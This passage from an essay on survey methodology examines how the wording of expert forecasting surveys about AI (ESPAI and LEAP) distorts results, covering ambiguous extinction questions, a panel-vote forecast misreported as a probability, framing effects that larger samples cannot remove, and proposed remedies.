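The extinction questions in ESPAI are also ambiguous. They concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a future counts in which people live comfortably but machines make all the important decisions, or one in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else forever. Two respondents with identical expectations could answer 20% and 2% because only the first counts both of these futures.

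Grace chose the broad wording to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She accepts that the answers therefore don't show how much probability respondents give to literal extinction. She sees some signs that extinction makes up a small part of the total probability, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She also suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind.

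A headline that shortens the result to a "risk of extinction" therefore overstates that risk by an unknown amount, because the chance of extinction can't be higher than the chance of extinction or another outcome. The broader question also makes ESPAI's figures a poor match for the tournament's, which cover only extinction by 2100.

Respondents' answers to the variants of the question are also slightly inconsistent. In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability was 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, but 10% for one caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may make the catastrophe easier to imagine, though chance could explain much of the difference. In 2023, 47% of those answering the general question and 51% of those answering the one about control gave a probability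 of at least 10%, a difference of less than two standard errors.

Separate questions about literal extinction and about disempowerment without extinction would remove most of the ambiguity. The organisers could add the two answers together to continue the existing series, although splitting the question might change the total.

### A forecast of opinion reported as a forecast of events

Organisers can misread their own questions too. One question in LEAP's first round described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

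In November 2025, two readers pointed out online that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, since people will disagree about what the word means. The Institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the x that minimises

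0.2(85 − x)² + 0.8(15 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 15 = 29, so she should answer 29%, although she thinks rapid progress has only a 20% chance. If everyone on the panel reasoned this way with these figures, an average answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress about an 11% chance.

Nobody can do this conversion for the real panel, because panelists weren't asked how well they expected one another to judge. An expert who was certain that the panel would split 29 to 71 would also answer 29%, whatever she thought about AI. Many panelists probably didn't reason this way. The scenarios took more than three pages to describe, and at least one superforecaster later admitted mistaking the question for a different one. The result therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

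The Institute corrected its report and its public summary within a few weeks, and both now describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. But rewording the result cannot recover the probabilities that readers wanted.

The researchers had a good reason to ask panelists how the panel would vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. One of the researchers also replied, fairly, that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. A better design would have asked each panelist for her own probability first and then for her prediction of the vote. The researchers could still have scored the predictions, and the two answers would have been harder to confuse.

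The correction didn't resolve another of the critics' objections. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents who expected less progress still had to pick "slow", and that label may have suggested that they should expect at least this much. A member of the research team replied that "best match" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

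### Why a larger survey doesn't help

A framing effect is a shared bias, in the sense used in the error formula. Everyone who sees the fixed-years format is subject to the same push towards later dates, so averaging their answers leaves it in place. Suppose one format shifts answers by g₁ years on average and the other by g₂. With half the respondents in each, the combined average is wrong by

(g₁ + g₂)/2

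however many people take part. The shifts cancel only if they are equal and opposite, and the survey measures only the difference between them, g₁ − g₂.

Adding respondents makes the estimate of the gap between the two question formats more precise, but it does not shrink the gap. If the answers have a standard deviation of 30 years and 1,714 of them are divided equally between the formats, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 years. Four times as many answers would halve the standard error to about 0.7 years.

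The published confidence band around the HLMI curve does not include uncertainty from question wording or from any bias the respondents share. Forecasts differed by 17 years between the two question formats and by 69 years between the two milestones, which suggests that wording adds much more uncertainty than the band shows.

### Finding and reducing framing effects

Of the remedies here, only using several framings, as ESPAI does, reliably reveals the problem. A survey with one framing of each question would have reported a single date, with no sign that a small change to the question could move it by decades. Using several framings also limits the effect of one bad question. It can't show which framing is best, and the average still depends on which framings the organisers included. A third framing that gave later dates than the other two would have made the headline date later.

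Pilot interviews can reveal that respondents misunderstand a question, but they are less likely to reveal a framing effect. Grace's team asked test respondents to explain aloud how they interpreted and answered each question as they took the survey. An interviewer who heard a LEAP panelist reason about the chance of rapid progress, instead of about other panelists' votes, would have noticed the misunderstanding. But someone who dates HLMI to 2040 and someone else who dates FAOL to 2110 may both understand their questions and give sensible reasons.

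Consistency checks ask the same person related questions. After a respondent forecasts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, the survey software could ask about full automation of labour (FAOL) and point out any large gap between the two dates. The respondent could then change one of them, or explain why machines that can do every task would still be unable to do some job. These explanations would help show whether researchers see a real difference that the definitions miss. The check has to come after the main questions, or it would alter the answers that organisers compare with earlier rounds.

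Surveys could also show respondents what their answers imply. In ESPAI, respondents type numbers into boxes and, as Adamczewski notes in his reanalysis, never see the curve that the team later fits to them. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A chart could show her that this implies roughly a 25% chance within ten years. The median answer to that question in the other format was 10%. If 25% seems too high to her, she could adjust the curve until both the years and the probabilities look right.

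Showing respondents a curve also influences their answers, since a hurried respondent may accept whatever shape the software draws. Random assignment can measure this effect too. Half the respondents would begin with fixed years and half with fixed probabilities, and all of them would then see and adjust their own curves. If the two groups' estimates moved from 17 and 34 years to nearly the same date, that date would be a better estimate of what researchers believe than any combination of the first answers. If the estimates stayed far apart, researchers probably have no settled view, and a range of dates would describe their opinion more accurately than a single year. The exercise might add a few minutes to a 16-minute survey, but a few hundred people would be enough to try it.
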